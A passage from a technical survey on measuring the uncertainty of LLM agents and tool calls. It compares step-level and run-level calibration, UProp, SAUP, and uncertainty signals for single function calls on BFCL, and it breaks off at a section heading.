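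The full sum has a different limitation, which is that it measures the variation of everything in the run, whereas Lymperopoulos and Sarathy wanted to measure the variation of the answer. In the original yes/no example, leaving aside the opening term, the full sum is 0.96 bits, the same as the strong tool approximation. But the full sum also includes variation that doesn't affect the answer. If an agent looks up the town's population before its water use in half of its runs, and after it in the other half, the sum rises by 1 bit though the answer stays the same. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, because high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent lacks knowledge, or only that several actions would be equally good. They want successful runs to have lower total uncertainty than failed ones on average, but the formula does not guarantee this; for example, the run with the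 wrong growth rate has a total of zero.

The full sum also requires a number for each observation. The agent's own model could supply it, since a language model can assign a probability to text it didn't write. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. Kimi-K2.5 always played the customer, and the agent was either GPT-4.1 or Kimi-K2.5 with different instructions. For each run, they averaged the negative log probability of the customer's messages twice, once using the probabilities from the model that wrote them and once using those the agent's model assigned as it read them.

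The two sets of averages had markedly different distributions, so the agent's probabilities were a poor substitute for those of the source. A separate model did better in many cases when Oh and colleagues told it to act as an impartial observer and predict the next message. They tested only the customer's messages, not tool results, and compared overall distributions instead of matching the values run by run. They could make this comparison because the customer was a language model with known probabilities, which are not available for a human customer or a web page.

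Even an exact probability for a tool result would only measure how predictable the result was. A model that had seen the old census in its training data might well expect a population of 40,000 and so give the outdated page a high probability.

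## Why good confidence at each step does not give good confidence in the whole run

Entropies add up along a run, but multiplying an agent's stated confidence in each step can give a badly wrong confidence for the whole run, even if every step confidence is perfectly calibrated. For three steps at 90% confidence each, the multiplication gives 73% for the run.

### Step-level and run-level calibration

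Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ achieves its own goal, such as finding the right page, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $Y$ be 1 if the whole run succeeds. Lin and colleagues call a step confidence $c_t$ calibrated if

$$P(Y_t=1\mid c_t=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that the agent gives. Run-level calibration concerns a forecast $\hat R_t$, which is the agent's estimate after step $t$ that the run will end in success. The forecast is calibrated if

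$$P(Y=1\mid \hat R_t=r)=r$$

for every value $r$ and for each $t$ separately, counting only the runs that last at least $t$ steps. Without the separate treatment, a forecast that was 20 points too low at the first step and 20 points too high at the last could pass as calibrated.

Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that calibrated confidence at each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole run. An agent takes two steps, and both succeed if a single flip of a fair coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so an agent that gives each a confidence of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated on the steps. Multiplying the two confidences gives 1/4 for the whole run, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step succeeds on tails instead, the step confidences are still calibrated and their product is still 1/4, but the run never succeeds.

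In a real run, later steps that rely on the first document the agent finds tend to succeed or fail together, because they all depend on that document. A shared budget can have the opposite effect if the effort that makes one step succeed leaves too little for the next.

The range of possible success rates for a whole run widens with more steps. Suppose a run has ten steps that must all succeed, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.95. If the steps are independent, the run succeeds with probability $0.95^{10}\approx0.60$. If all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, it succeeds 95% of the time. If no two failures ever fall in the same run, it succeeds only 50% of the time, because the failures are spread over half of the runs. The ten confidences are identical in all three cases, so any formula that uses only those numbers gives the same result for each.

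### How the link between steps enters the formula

For two steps, the missing term is a covariance. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the steps' success rates. The product $Y_1Y_2$ is 1 only if both steps succeed, so its average is the probability that both do. The covariance of $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ is by definition that average minus $p_1p_2$. It also equals their correlation $\rho$ times their standard deviations, which for variables that are 0 or 1 are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Therefore

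$$P(Y_1=1,\,Y_2=1)=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the coin example the last term is $\rho/4$, so the joint probability is 1/2 when $\rho=1$ and 0 when $\rho=-1$. For two steps that each succeed with probability 0.95, a correlation of 0.3 raises the probability that both succeed only from 0.903 to 0.917. The effect can be much larger over many steps, where correlations between pairs of steps are not enough to determine it.

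Multiplication does work with the right factors. Let $q_k$ be the probability that step $k$ succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. If a run succeeds exactly when all its $T$ steps do, its success rate $R$ is the product of the $q_k$. The naive product uses the overall success rates $p_k$ instead. Proposition 2 of Lin and colleagues limits the resulting error:

$$\Big|R-\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big|\le\sum_{k=2}^{T}|q_k-p_k|,\qquad q_k-p_k=\rho_k\sqrt{\frac{1-R_{k-1}}{R_{k-1}}\,p_k(1-p_k)}.$$

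Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and success at step $k$. If these correlations are positive, the naive product is too low. The fraction grows as $R_{k-1}$ falls, so weak correlations matter more in long runs. For the same reason, the bound soon stops being useful. With 20 steps that each succeed 90% of the time, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

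The proposition is about the steps' true success rates, which the agent doesn't know. The agent's stated confidences add a separate error, often in the opposite direction. If ten independent steps each succeed 95% of the time but the agent states 98% confidence in each, multiplying the stated confidences gives 0.82, while the true probability that all ten succeed is 0.60.

### Agents that try again

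Multiplying the confidences of the steps to get confidence in the whole run assumes that no later step can repair a failed one. Agents often repair failures by rewording a search or correcting code that crashed. Suppose a search finds the right page 70% of the time, and the agent searches once more if the first attempt fails. If the attempts are independent, the agent finds the page in 91% of runs, but multiplying two confidences of 0.7 gives 0.49.

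Multiplying step confidences can still work if a step counts as successful whenever the run can still succeed after it, because a run then succeeds exactly when all its steps do. But nobody can observe during the run whether success is still possible, and estimating that is the same problem as forecasting the run's outcome. Lin and colleagues therefore measure run-level calibration by comparing forecasts with the final outcome, which doesn't require assuming that a run succeeds exactly when all its steps do.

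### Measurements on real runs

The measurements come from four sets of runs. Two used the same 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, with a limit of six steps per question. One of these tested Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, and the other tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger commercial model. The remaining two sets used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. Qwen3.5-9B completed 512 runs and Llama-3.1-8B completed 416. At every step, the agent gave its confidence in the current action and its forecast for the whole run.

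The trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) is the ordinary ECE computed over all forecasts, called checkpoints, pooled across all runs. Each forecast is scored against the final outcome of its run. Longer runs count for more because they have more checkpoints.

For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA the pooled TC-ECE was 0.125. The figures for separate steps look quite different:

| Step | Runs that reached it | Average forecast | Share that succeeded | Gap |
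|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.490 | 0.657 | −0.166 |
| 2 | 299 | 0.634 | 0.659 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 256 | 0.842 | 0.680 | +0.163 |
| 4 | 55 | 0.624 | 0.345 | +0.278 |
| 5 | 29 | 0.559 | 0.276 | +0.283 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.453 | 0.133 | +0.320 |

The agent starts out underconfident and ends up overconfident, partly because the mix of remaining runs changes. Most runs finish by step 3 and most of those succeed, so the runs that continue are mostly in trouble. The agent lowers its forecast at step 4, but the success rate falls much further.

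Correcting the pooled forecasts can still leave individual steps badly calibrated. Lin and colleagues fitted a single rising curve that converts each stated forecast into an observed success rate. This cut the pooled TC-ECE to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but the gap at step 6 grew to +0.414.

Forecasts were too high late in the run in all four sets of runs. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 0.117 too low on average over the first ten steps and 0.420 too high over the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B's were too high throughout, by 0.301 early and 0.832 late. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident at every step. It answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (71.7% against 65.7%), but its calibration error (TC-ECE) was twice as high, at 0.248. Its late forecasts were 0.608 too high, but that figure comes from only 13 checkpoints, so its size is uncertain.

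The agents were underconfident about single steps but overconfident about the whole run. Over the last ten steps on ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B's step confidence was 0.311 too low, while its forecast for the run was 0.420 too high. Checking the calibration of only one of these numbers would therefore have been misleading about the other.

### How strongly step errors are linked

ALFWorld comes with a hand-written expert program that can plan the rest of a task from any position. Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it made that plan longer. Since a hard game could cause errors at many steps without one error leading to another, they measured the correlation $\rho_k$ within repeated runs of the same game. It averaged 0.035 for Qwen3.5-9B, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.067, and 0.021 for Llama-3.1-8B, with an interval that includes zero. When they also counted a step as wrong if it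 made no progress, the correlation was much higher, at 0.395 for Qwen and 0.265 for Llama. The dependence between steps therefore varies greatly with what counts as an error.

Even under the lenient definition, the naive product of the step success rates was clearly too low. After 20 steps, 62.2% of Qwen3.5-9B's runs had a clean record, while the product was 49.0%. After 50 steps, the figures were 27.4% and 13.9%. The bound allowed an error of 23.3 percentage points at 20 steps, where the actual error was 13.2 points. By 50 steps it allowed 75.7 points, which is too loose to be very informative.

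Avoiding wrong steps also did not guarantee success. Of the 512 runs, 201 contained a wrong step, and about 20 of these succeeded anyway. The published rates imply that roughly 70 of the other 311 failed, presumably because steps that achieve nothing don't count as wrong but still use up the budget. Agents often undid their errors: in about 60% of the runs with a wrong step, the remaining plan later returned to its length before the first error. Yet only 10% of these runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B, because the recovery had used up too many steps. Both models had stated an average confidence of about 0.85 in the action that became their first error.

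A smaller experiment separates the effect of linked errors from that of overconfidence. Qwen2.5-32B answered 150 chains of four unrelated school mathematics problems, each chain in one conversation, and got all four right in 42.0% of chains. Multiplying its true success rates gives 37.2%, which is slightly too low because the errors had a correlation of 0.089. Multiplying its stated confidences gives 84.0%, twice the real figure. The correlation was indistinguishable from zero when the model answered each problem in a separate conversation, and also when the questions were trivia. No step in these chains has to use a tool result from an earlier step, so errors are probably more closely linked in most agents' work.

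### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues also fitted a simple model that predicts success from the step number alone, without using the question, the actions or the tool results. The table gives the TC-ECE first and then the AUROC over all checkpoints.

| Signal | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated forecast | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
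| Product of step confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Step number only | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

The baseline is well calibrated, as expected, because it learned from the outcomes of other runs and the agents' forecasts did not. Its AUROC on ALFWorld is stronger evidence against the forecasts. Successful runs on ALFWorld tend to end early, while failing runs continue towards the limit, so a run still going at step 40 will probably fail. The agents did not take this into account. After Lin and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts on past outcomes, TC-ECE fell to 0.008 but AUROC rose only to 0.549.

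Llama-3.1-8B's AUROC of 0.293 is far worse than guessing. Some of this comes from pooling checkpoints from different steps. The gaps imply that the model's average forecast rose from about 0.6 in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten. Failing runs supply most of the late checkpoints, so the rise alone gives many of them higher forecasts than the early checkpoints of successful runs. The model might rank runs better if they were all compared at the same step, but a monitor with one fixed threshold would face this problem.

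The order of these signals was different on HotpotQA. With Qwen2.5-32B, the product of step confidences ranked runs better than the step number did, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The stated forecast had a smaller advantage over the step number, which was not significant after the correction. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, most runs were so short that the step number ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495), and both the forecast and the product of step confidences did better. Whether an agent's stated confidence adds anything to the step number therefore depends on the task and the model.

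A fair baseline must not use the final length of a run, because nobody knows it while the run is in progress. On HotpotQA, 77.1% of the runs that ended in exactly three steps succeeded, compared with 13.3% of those that reached the limit of six. Giving the baseline the final length raised its AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645.

### UProp: uncertainty inherited from earlier steps

Some methods try to model how steps depend on one another instead of multiplying or averaging their scores. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a step into its own part and a part inherited from earlier steps. Write $A_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $x$ for the task. Then

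$$H(A_t\mid x)=\underbrace{H(A_t\mid A_{1:t-1},x)}_{\text{own}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}I(A_t;A_i\mid A_{i+1:t-1},x)}_{\text{inherited}}.$$

In the example of the two towns that share a name, suppose the agent picks one at random for its first lookup, then looks up the population of the same town. The first action determines the second, so the second has zero uncertainty of its own. But given only the question, the agent is equally likely to look up either town's population, so the second action inherits 1 bit of uncertainty from the first. A signal computed only from the second step would miss this.

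UProp adds up the two parts over all the steps. Duan and colleagues present the sum as an estimate of the entropy of the whole run, but this can't be right in general, because by the chain rule that entropy is the sum of the steps' own parts alone. In the example, the entropy is 1 bit, but UProp gives 2 bits because it counts the random choice again when the second step inherits it. The score is better understood as a weighting that counts early doubt more if later steps depend on it.

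Computing the inherited part exactly would require following every path that the agent might have taken. Instead, the method samples ten runs. At each step it draws $N=10$ candidate actions, and the agent carries out one of them. The estimate of what step $t$ inherits from the step before is

$$\widehat I_t=-\log\sum_{n=1}^{N}K\big(d(a^{(n)}_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big),$$

where $a_{t-1}$ is the action taken, the $a^{(n)}_{t-1}$ are the candidates, $d$ measures how much two actions differ as text, and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that is largest when they are identical. The estimate is high if the candidates differed from the action taken. Contributions from earlier steps enter in the same way, and a final division reduces the advantage that short runs would otherwise have.

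This estimate contains nothing about step $t$ itself, because the derivation assumes that similar actions lead to similar next steps, which makes the next step's probabilities cancel. The method therefore also counts a harmless choice, such as which of two facts to look up first, as uncertainty that carries over to later steps.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on 144 tasks in a Linux terminal and 200 yes/no questions that require several Wikipedia lookups. On the terminal tasks, UProp's average AUROC was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for plain entropy averaged over the steps and 0.738 for semantic entropy. On the questions, UProp averaged 0.628, plain entropy 0.593 and semantic entropy 0.574. UProp beat plain entropy in eight of the ten combinations of model and task set, although some margins were tiny.

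Removing the inherited part of UProp lowered AUROC on the terminal tasks by 0.044 to 0.067, which suggests that this part is important. But for four of the five models, what remained scored lower than the plain entropy baseline, so the drop overstates UProp's gain over a simple average, which was 0.023 on the terminal tasks and 0.035 on the questions. With the default settings, UProp also needs about 500 generated actions for a five-step task. Lin and colleagues point out that repeating a run may not even be possible if its actions send messages or delete files.

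UProp assumes that the agent's actions determine the environment's response, so it drops tool results from its formulas. This is reasonable for a Linux terminal that starts each run in the same state. However, the formulas have no term for a tool that errs at random. A tool that always returns the same wrong page satisfies the assumption, but the page adds no uncertainty to the score.

### SAUP: weighting steps by the agent's situation

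An earlier method does use the tool results. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, multiply each step's uncertainty $U_i$ by a weight $W_i$ and combine the $N$ steps as a root mean square:

$$U_{\text{run}}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_iU_i)^2}.$$

The uncertainty of step $i$, $U_i$, is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the agent's reasoning and action at that step. The weight is meant to be large when the agent has strayed from the task, so a step with uncertainty 0.2 and weight 3 counts for more than one with uncertainty 0.4 and weight 1.

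Two distances between texts determine the weight. One measures how far the agent's reasoning, actions and tool results are from the question, and the other measures how far a tool result is from the action that requested it. A small language model trained on reading comprehension computes both. The simplest version of SAUP adds the two distances. The main version passes them to a hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from a series of measurements. The three possible states are a correct course, a moderate deviation and a large deviation. To train this model, people have to label example runs by hand.

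Zhao and colleagues ran agents built on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o on three sets of questions, with access to Wikipedia or Google search. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set, length-normalized entropy had an AUROC of 0.626 without combining steps. An unweighted root mean square over all steps reached 0.668, the simple distance weights 0.726, and the hidden Markov model 0.735. Most of the improvement came from the distances, and the hand labels added little. The full method beat the unweighted version by 0.086 to 0.203 on yes/no questions, but scored slightly lower with GPT-4o on HotpotQA (0.778 against 0.782).

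Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit where the method can be used, because they are expensive and may not carry over to more complex tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* (2026) adapts SAUP to programming tasks and replaces the learned distances with simple weights for different kinds of action.

Neither Duan and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compared their scores with the step number or reported calibration. Lin and colleagues left both methods out of their measurements because their recorded runs lacked the extra samples and trained weights that the methods require. It is therefore unknown whether either method would beat a step counter on runs of 50 steps.

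SAUP's distances can reveal a search that returned something irrelevant, but not a relevant page that is wrong. The page with the old census figure is about the right town and answers the agent's query, so both distances would be small. A larger weight wouldn't help much either, because it multiplies the model's own uncertainty, $U_i$, which is close to zero if the model copies the outdated figure with almost complete confidence.

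## Tests on single function calls

An agent can make its first error in the tool call. Researchers can study this step separately by asking a model for a call and checking it without running it. The model receives a request and the definitions of one or more functions, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters, and writes a call such as `calculate_triangle_area(base=10, height=5)`. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used benchmark, pairs such requests with reference answers.

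Ye and colleagues tested the main uncertainty signals on 1,000 BFCL requests that the available functions can answer. Some requests require one call to the only function available, while others require a choice between functions, several calls, or both. Eight open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters, each answered every request once by always taking the most probable token and ten more times by random sampling. An answer counted as correct if its parsed functions and arguments matched the reference.

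Averaged over the eight models, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.76, semantic entropy 0.72 and P(True) 0.68. Sequence probability therefore did best while taking the least compute, although semantic entropy had a clear lead on factual questions. Sequence probability's lead here is less certain. When Ye and colleagues compared it with an improved version of semantic entropy, model by model, the difference was not significant on any set of answerable requests. Sampling with more randomness, or drawing 30 samples instead of ten, closed the gap. It is safest to conclude only that ten extra samples bring no clear benefit for answerable requests.

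This experiment covers only one term in the entropy sum for a tool-using agent, $H(a\mid x)$, the uncertainty in the model's choice of call. The model receives no tool results, so every real error is its own. Ye and colleagues left out the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks.

They also excluded answers that the parser could not read, which made up 3.4% of answers on average but about 17% for Gemma-3-4B. Counting these answers as wrong barely changed the ranking of the signals, and an unreadable call can't do any damage because it never runs.

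The reference answers are another source of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 496 tasks from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL, and disagreed with the automatic verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). This rate may not apply to single calls, because it covers all four benchmarks, some of which use a language model as the judge.

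### Why repeated calls look alike

The function definitions leave a model few ways to write a call. Across the eight models, the average token probability was 0.97 on function calls, compared with 0.71 on questions that people had typed into Google. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 groups on function calls, compared with 6.4 on the Google questions.

In one of the examples, Qwen2.5-7B had to look up events in French history and the value of two sculptures by Rodin. Its last call was

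`get_sculpture_value(sculpture="The Kiss", artist="Auguste Rodin", year=1882)`

The function has no parameter called `year`, so the answer was wrong. All the samples contained the same mistake. They differed only in details such as whether a list began with a double or single quotation mark, so the entropy over meanings would be zero.

The model gave the token `year` a probability slightly below 1, which lowered the sequence probability. Sampling often fails to reveal uncertainty this small. If a model gives the right continuation a probability of 3%, ten samples will all miss it about 74% of the time ($0.97^{10}$), whereas the sequence probability always reflects that 3%.

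A program that compares the call with the function's definition would always catch this mistake, so it is a better check than an uncertainty signal. Uncertainty signals are more useful for calls that are valid but wrong, such as one that looks up the wrong sculpture.

### Two adaptations to the form of a call

The NLI model that normally groups samples for semantic entropy works badly on function calls, as it does on programs. With Qwen2.5-7B, grouping by NLI gave an AUROC of 0.60, while grouping only samples with identical text gave 0.75. Ye and colleagues therefore grouped by identical text in their main comparison.

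Identical text is too strict, however. These two calls do the same thing:

`get_sculpture_value(sculpture="The Kiss", artist="Auguste Rodin")`

`get_sculpture_value(artist='Auguste Rodin', sculpture='The Kiss')`

If five of ten samples took each form, the entropy would be 0.69 even though all ten made the same call. Ye and colleagues instead parsed each call into an abstract syntax tree, here a function name and a set of named arguments, and grouped calls with the same content, so that the order of the arguments and the style of quotation marks made no difference. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on all answerable requests. The median gain across models was positive on nine of the ten sets of requests, but significant on only one.

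The other adaptation counts only the meaningful tokens towards the sequence probability. In the call with the wrong year, these are the tokens that determine the function, the parameters and their values, and the commas and brackets that determine whether another argument or call follows. Equals signs don't count because the format requires them, and the later tokens of a name don't count because the first token has usually determined which name it is. A short set of rules can identify the meaningful tokens without access to the right answer. For the Ministral model, these rules kept 54% of the tokens.

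The table gives AUROC averaged over the eight models. "Multiple" means the model has to choose between functions, and "parallel" means it has to make several calls.

| Requests | Sequence probability | Sequence probability, meaningful tokens | Semantic entropy, identical text | Semantic entropy, parsed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
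| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Parallel and multiple | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| All answerable | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| All, plus unanswerable | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Scoring only the meaningful tokens clearly improves calibration. Ye and colleagues measured this with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids hard bins, and the error fell from 0.147 to 0.091. The method also seems to improve ranking, but not reliably. On all answerable requests, the median difference across models was zero, and no set of requests showed a significant gain.

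Arithmetic probably explains much of this. Sequence probability is underconfident because it multiplies many numbers slightly below 1. A call of 60 tokens at 0.997 each gets a confidence of 0.84, and counting only 33 of those tokens raises it to 0.91. Length-normalized probability is badly overconfident because the average token has a probability of 0.97, while fewer than 90% of the answers are right. The lowest single token probability was the best calibrated of the unadapted scores, with an error of 0.075, and restricting it to meaningful tokens reduced the error to 0.053.

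P(True) is harder to correct. Roughly 75% of answers with a confidence of about 0.2 were right, compared with 63% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.8. Because accuracy falls and then rises as confidence increases, no curve that only rises can turn these confidences into accurate probabilities.

### Short and long calls under one threshold

Pooling tasks can lower a signal's AUROC, partly because the same score means different things for calls of different lengths. For example, a correct 20-token call with one token at probability 0.8 and the rest at 1 has a length-normalized probability of 0.989. An incorrect 80-token call with one token at 0.5 and the rest at 1 gets 0.991, so it ranks above the correct call.

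Length-normalized probability did worse on two sets of requests pooled together than on either set alone. Ye and colleagues report how much of the achievable reduction in errors a score delivers when a system uses it to withhold up to 30% of its answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than withholding at random. Length-normalized probability reached 0.34 on requests with a choice of functions and 0.37 on requests that also needed several calls, but 0.27 when the two sets were pooled.

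Pooling did not lower the score for sequence probability, which was 0.39 on each type and 0.41 on the mixture. Sequence probability favours short answers, which happens to help here because the models got 90% of the single-call requests right and only 79% of those with several calls. The number of tokens alone also became somewhat more informative after pooling, with its score rising from 0.13 and 0.09 on the separate types to 0.17 on the mixture. Favouring short answers would make sequence probability less informative in a mixture where the long calls were the easy ones.

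### What a system gains by withholding calls

A developer can't tell directly from an AUROC of 0.78 how many errors a signal would prevent. On the requests that need several calls and a choice of functions, withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest adapted sequence probability raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 answers, 21 are wrong before any are withheld. About 10 of the remaining 70 are wrong, so withholding the other 30 stops about 11 errors but also holds back about 19 correct answers. Withholding 30 answers at random would have stopped about six errors.

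Semantic entropy does better by this measure than its AUROC suggests. Over all answerable requests, semantic entropy with parsed calls achieved 0.43 of the possible reduction in errors when withholding up to 30% of answers, compared with 0.40 for plain sequence probability and 0.44 for sequence probability with meaningful tokens. A developer who cares only about the most doubtful answers would therefore have little reason to prefer either adapted signal, except that semantic entropy requires ten samples.

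### Calls that should not be made at all

BFCL also contains 240 requests that the available function can't answer. One asks for the area of a triangle when the only function calculates a person's body mass index. The right response is to make no call. A refusal contains no call to score, so Ye and colleagues kept only the cases in which a model made a call anyway, 37 to 215 per model. With these added to the answerable requests, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.78. Its median advantage over semantic entropy with parsed calls was 0.040, which was significant here.

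The signals ranked differently in a later test on the same benchmark. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3, Llama and Gemma models of up to 32 billion parameters in 14 configurations, in eight of which the models wrote out their reasoning first. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.820, the average entropy of the output tokens 0.800, and sequence probability 0.685.

The two tests measure different things. Ye and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones, and counted an answer with the right function but a wrong argument as wrong. Malagnino and colleagues separated calls made when no function could serve the request from calls made when one was needed, whether or not the latter were correct. Detecting a bad argument doesn't improve a signal's score on their test and may even lower it. They also measured entropy over the reasoning tokens where a model produced them, while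 sequence probability covers only the call. This difference in coverage probably explains part of the gap, because averaging log probabilities over the answer alone gave 0.693, hardly better than summing them.

Their own method, T-Lens, uses the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the network computes at each token. It measures how far the state just before the call points towards words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" and away from their opposites. This gives one score for uncertainty and one for whether the tool fits the request. T-Lens also uses the entropy of the output tokens. With thresholds set to block 5% of needed calls, T-Lens stopped 52% of inappropriate ones, compared with 37% for P(True), 35% for entropy and 21% for sequence probability.

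Entropy did much worse on two other benchmarks, stopping 15% and 7% of inappropriate calls with the same drawback. Models can apparently choose an unsuitable tool even when their token probabilities show little uncertainty. T-Lens stopped 55% and 17%, though most of the evidence for the 55% figure comes from one Llama model, because the others made few inappropriate calls. On the second benchmark, P(True) stopped 35%.

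Thresholds set on one kind of request also blocked more needed calls than intended on another. Malagnino and colleagues set thresholds to block 5% of needed calls on requests written by experts. On requests from real users, the same thresholds blocked 15.5% of needed calls for entropy and 18.8% for T-Lens.

### Larger models

The best evidence on model size comes from *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 BFCL requests each. As a baseline, the paper used perplexity, which ranks calls exactly as length-normalized probability does. Perplexity's mean AUROC was 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion. However, AUROC varied widely among the smaller models, with a spread of 0.22, and there were only four large models.

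The higher figure may come partly from errors that ordinary software can catch without an uncertainty signal, because Yeats and colleagues counted unreadable calls and arguments of the wrong data type as errors. In the four large models, between 39% and 56% of the errors were plausible but wrong argument values, which are much harder for ordinary software to catch. The published AUROCs for perplexity don't separate these errors from the rest.

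Yeats and colleagues mainly studied probes, simple classifiers trained to recognize wrong calls from a model's hidden states. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80, and AUROC was about 0.06 higher for the large models than for the small ones. However, a threshold that catches 90% of wrong calls also flags about 34% of correct ones with the large models, and 50% to 60% with the small ones. Probes also need labelled examples for each model. *MICE for CATs* (2025) had earlier trained a classifier on the internal layers of Llama 3 models, and its confidence estimates for tool calls were at least as well calibrated as those of the baselines.

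A model's uncertainty about which tool to call may not be a useful sign of error. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the probability of the tool name alone ranked calls by Gemma-3-4B no better than chance, although the test included at most 19 errors per model.

Leading commercial models still make errors on this benchmark. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) tested 14 recent models on the current version of BFCL, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 got 84.5% right when it wrote its calls in the usual JSON format. Ye and colleagues could not include such models because their providers usually do not release token probabilities. Agreement across samples can still be measured without them. In the small models, agreement had an AUROC of 0.74 on answerable requests when calls were grouped by structure, so little accuracy was lost by doing without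 probabilities. The loss was larger when unanswerable requests were included, with an AUROC of 0.73 for agreement and 0.78 for sequence probability.

### The "I don't know" filter

A system can combine several uncertainty signals. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) built a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It uses two to five repeated calls and either lets the answer through or replaces it with "I don't know". Its inputs include how much the calls differ as text, the token probabilities, and how much the model's hidden states differ.

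Ordinary accuracy gives a wrong call the same score as no call, so it rewards guessing. Broecker and colleagues use a score that penalizes wrong calls,

$$\text{IDKS}=\frac{C-I}{N},$$

where $C$ is the number of correct calls, $I$ the number of incorrect ones and $N$ the total. A withheld call counts as zero. With these costs, a filter should withhold any call that has less than an even chance of being right. For an irreversible action such as a payment, a developer would want a heavier penalty.

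They tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives the score for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Requests | No filter | Filter using text only | Filter using all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen (synthetic requests) | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.541 |
| No suitable function | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.229 |
| Multiple | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Parallel | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.670 |
| Parallel and multiple | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
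| Simple, Java | −0.100 | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| Simple, JavaScript | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Simple, Python | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.743 |

Text alone helped in most cases. Token probabilities provided most of the further gain, and hidden states added little. When no function was suitable, text alone barely helped, which fits the finding that repeated samples are weakest on such requests. In Java, the filter with all inputs scored below zero, so never making a call would have been better.

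The training data overlap with some of the tests. Broecker and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini reword BFCL questions for training while keeping the functions and expected calls the same. Four of the eight test sets contain the original questions. This overlap can't explain all of the benefit, since the two largest gains were on the other four sets.

The score also counts a group of repeated calls as correct only if every call is correct, so each extra repeat lowers the unfiltered score. On APIGen and on parallel requests, the filter improved with more repeats, but only enough to offset this drop, and the final score stayed about the same.

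Some of the filter's mistakes came from harmless variation. It could treat the difference between `3x^2` and `3*x^2` as a sign of doubt, although they are the same formula. Parsing the call wouldn't fix this, because the difference is inside the value of an argument. The filter also made the opposite mistake. A model had to average a list of decimal numbers, but in all five repeats it wrote a call for a list of whole numbers. Because the repeats agreed, the filter let the call through. Broecker and colleagues suggest checking data types separately in such cases.

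## Experiments that change the retrieved documents

Tests on single function calls stop before the tool responds, so they can't show how its result affects a model's uncertainty. Researchers have mostly studied this effect with a simple design, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection once, adds what it finds to the prompt, and has the model answer the question. An agent may search many times within one task, but it goes through this step whenever it reads a result. RAG also makes experiments easy, because researchers can remove or replace the documents and measure the same uncertainty signals again.

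### Seven signals, with and without documents

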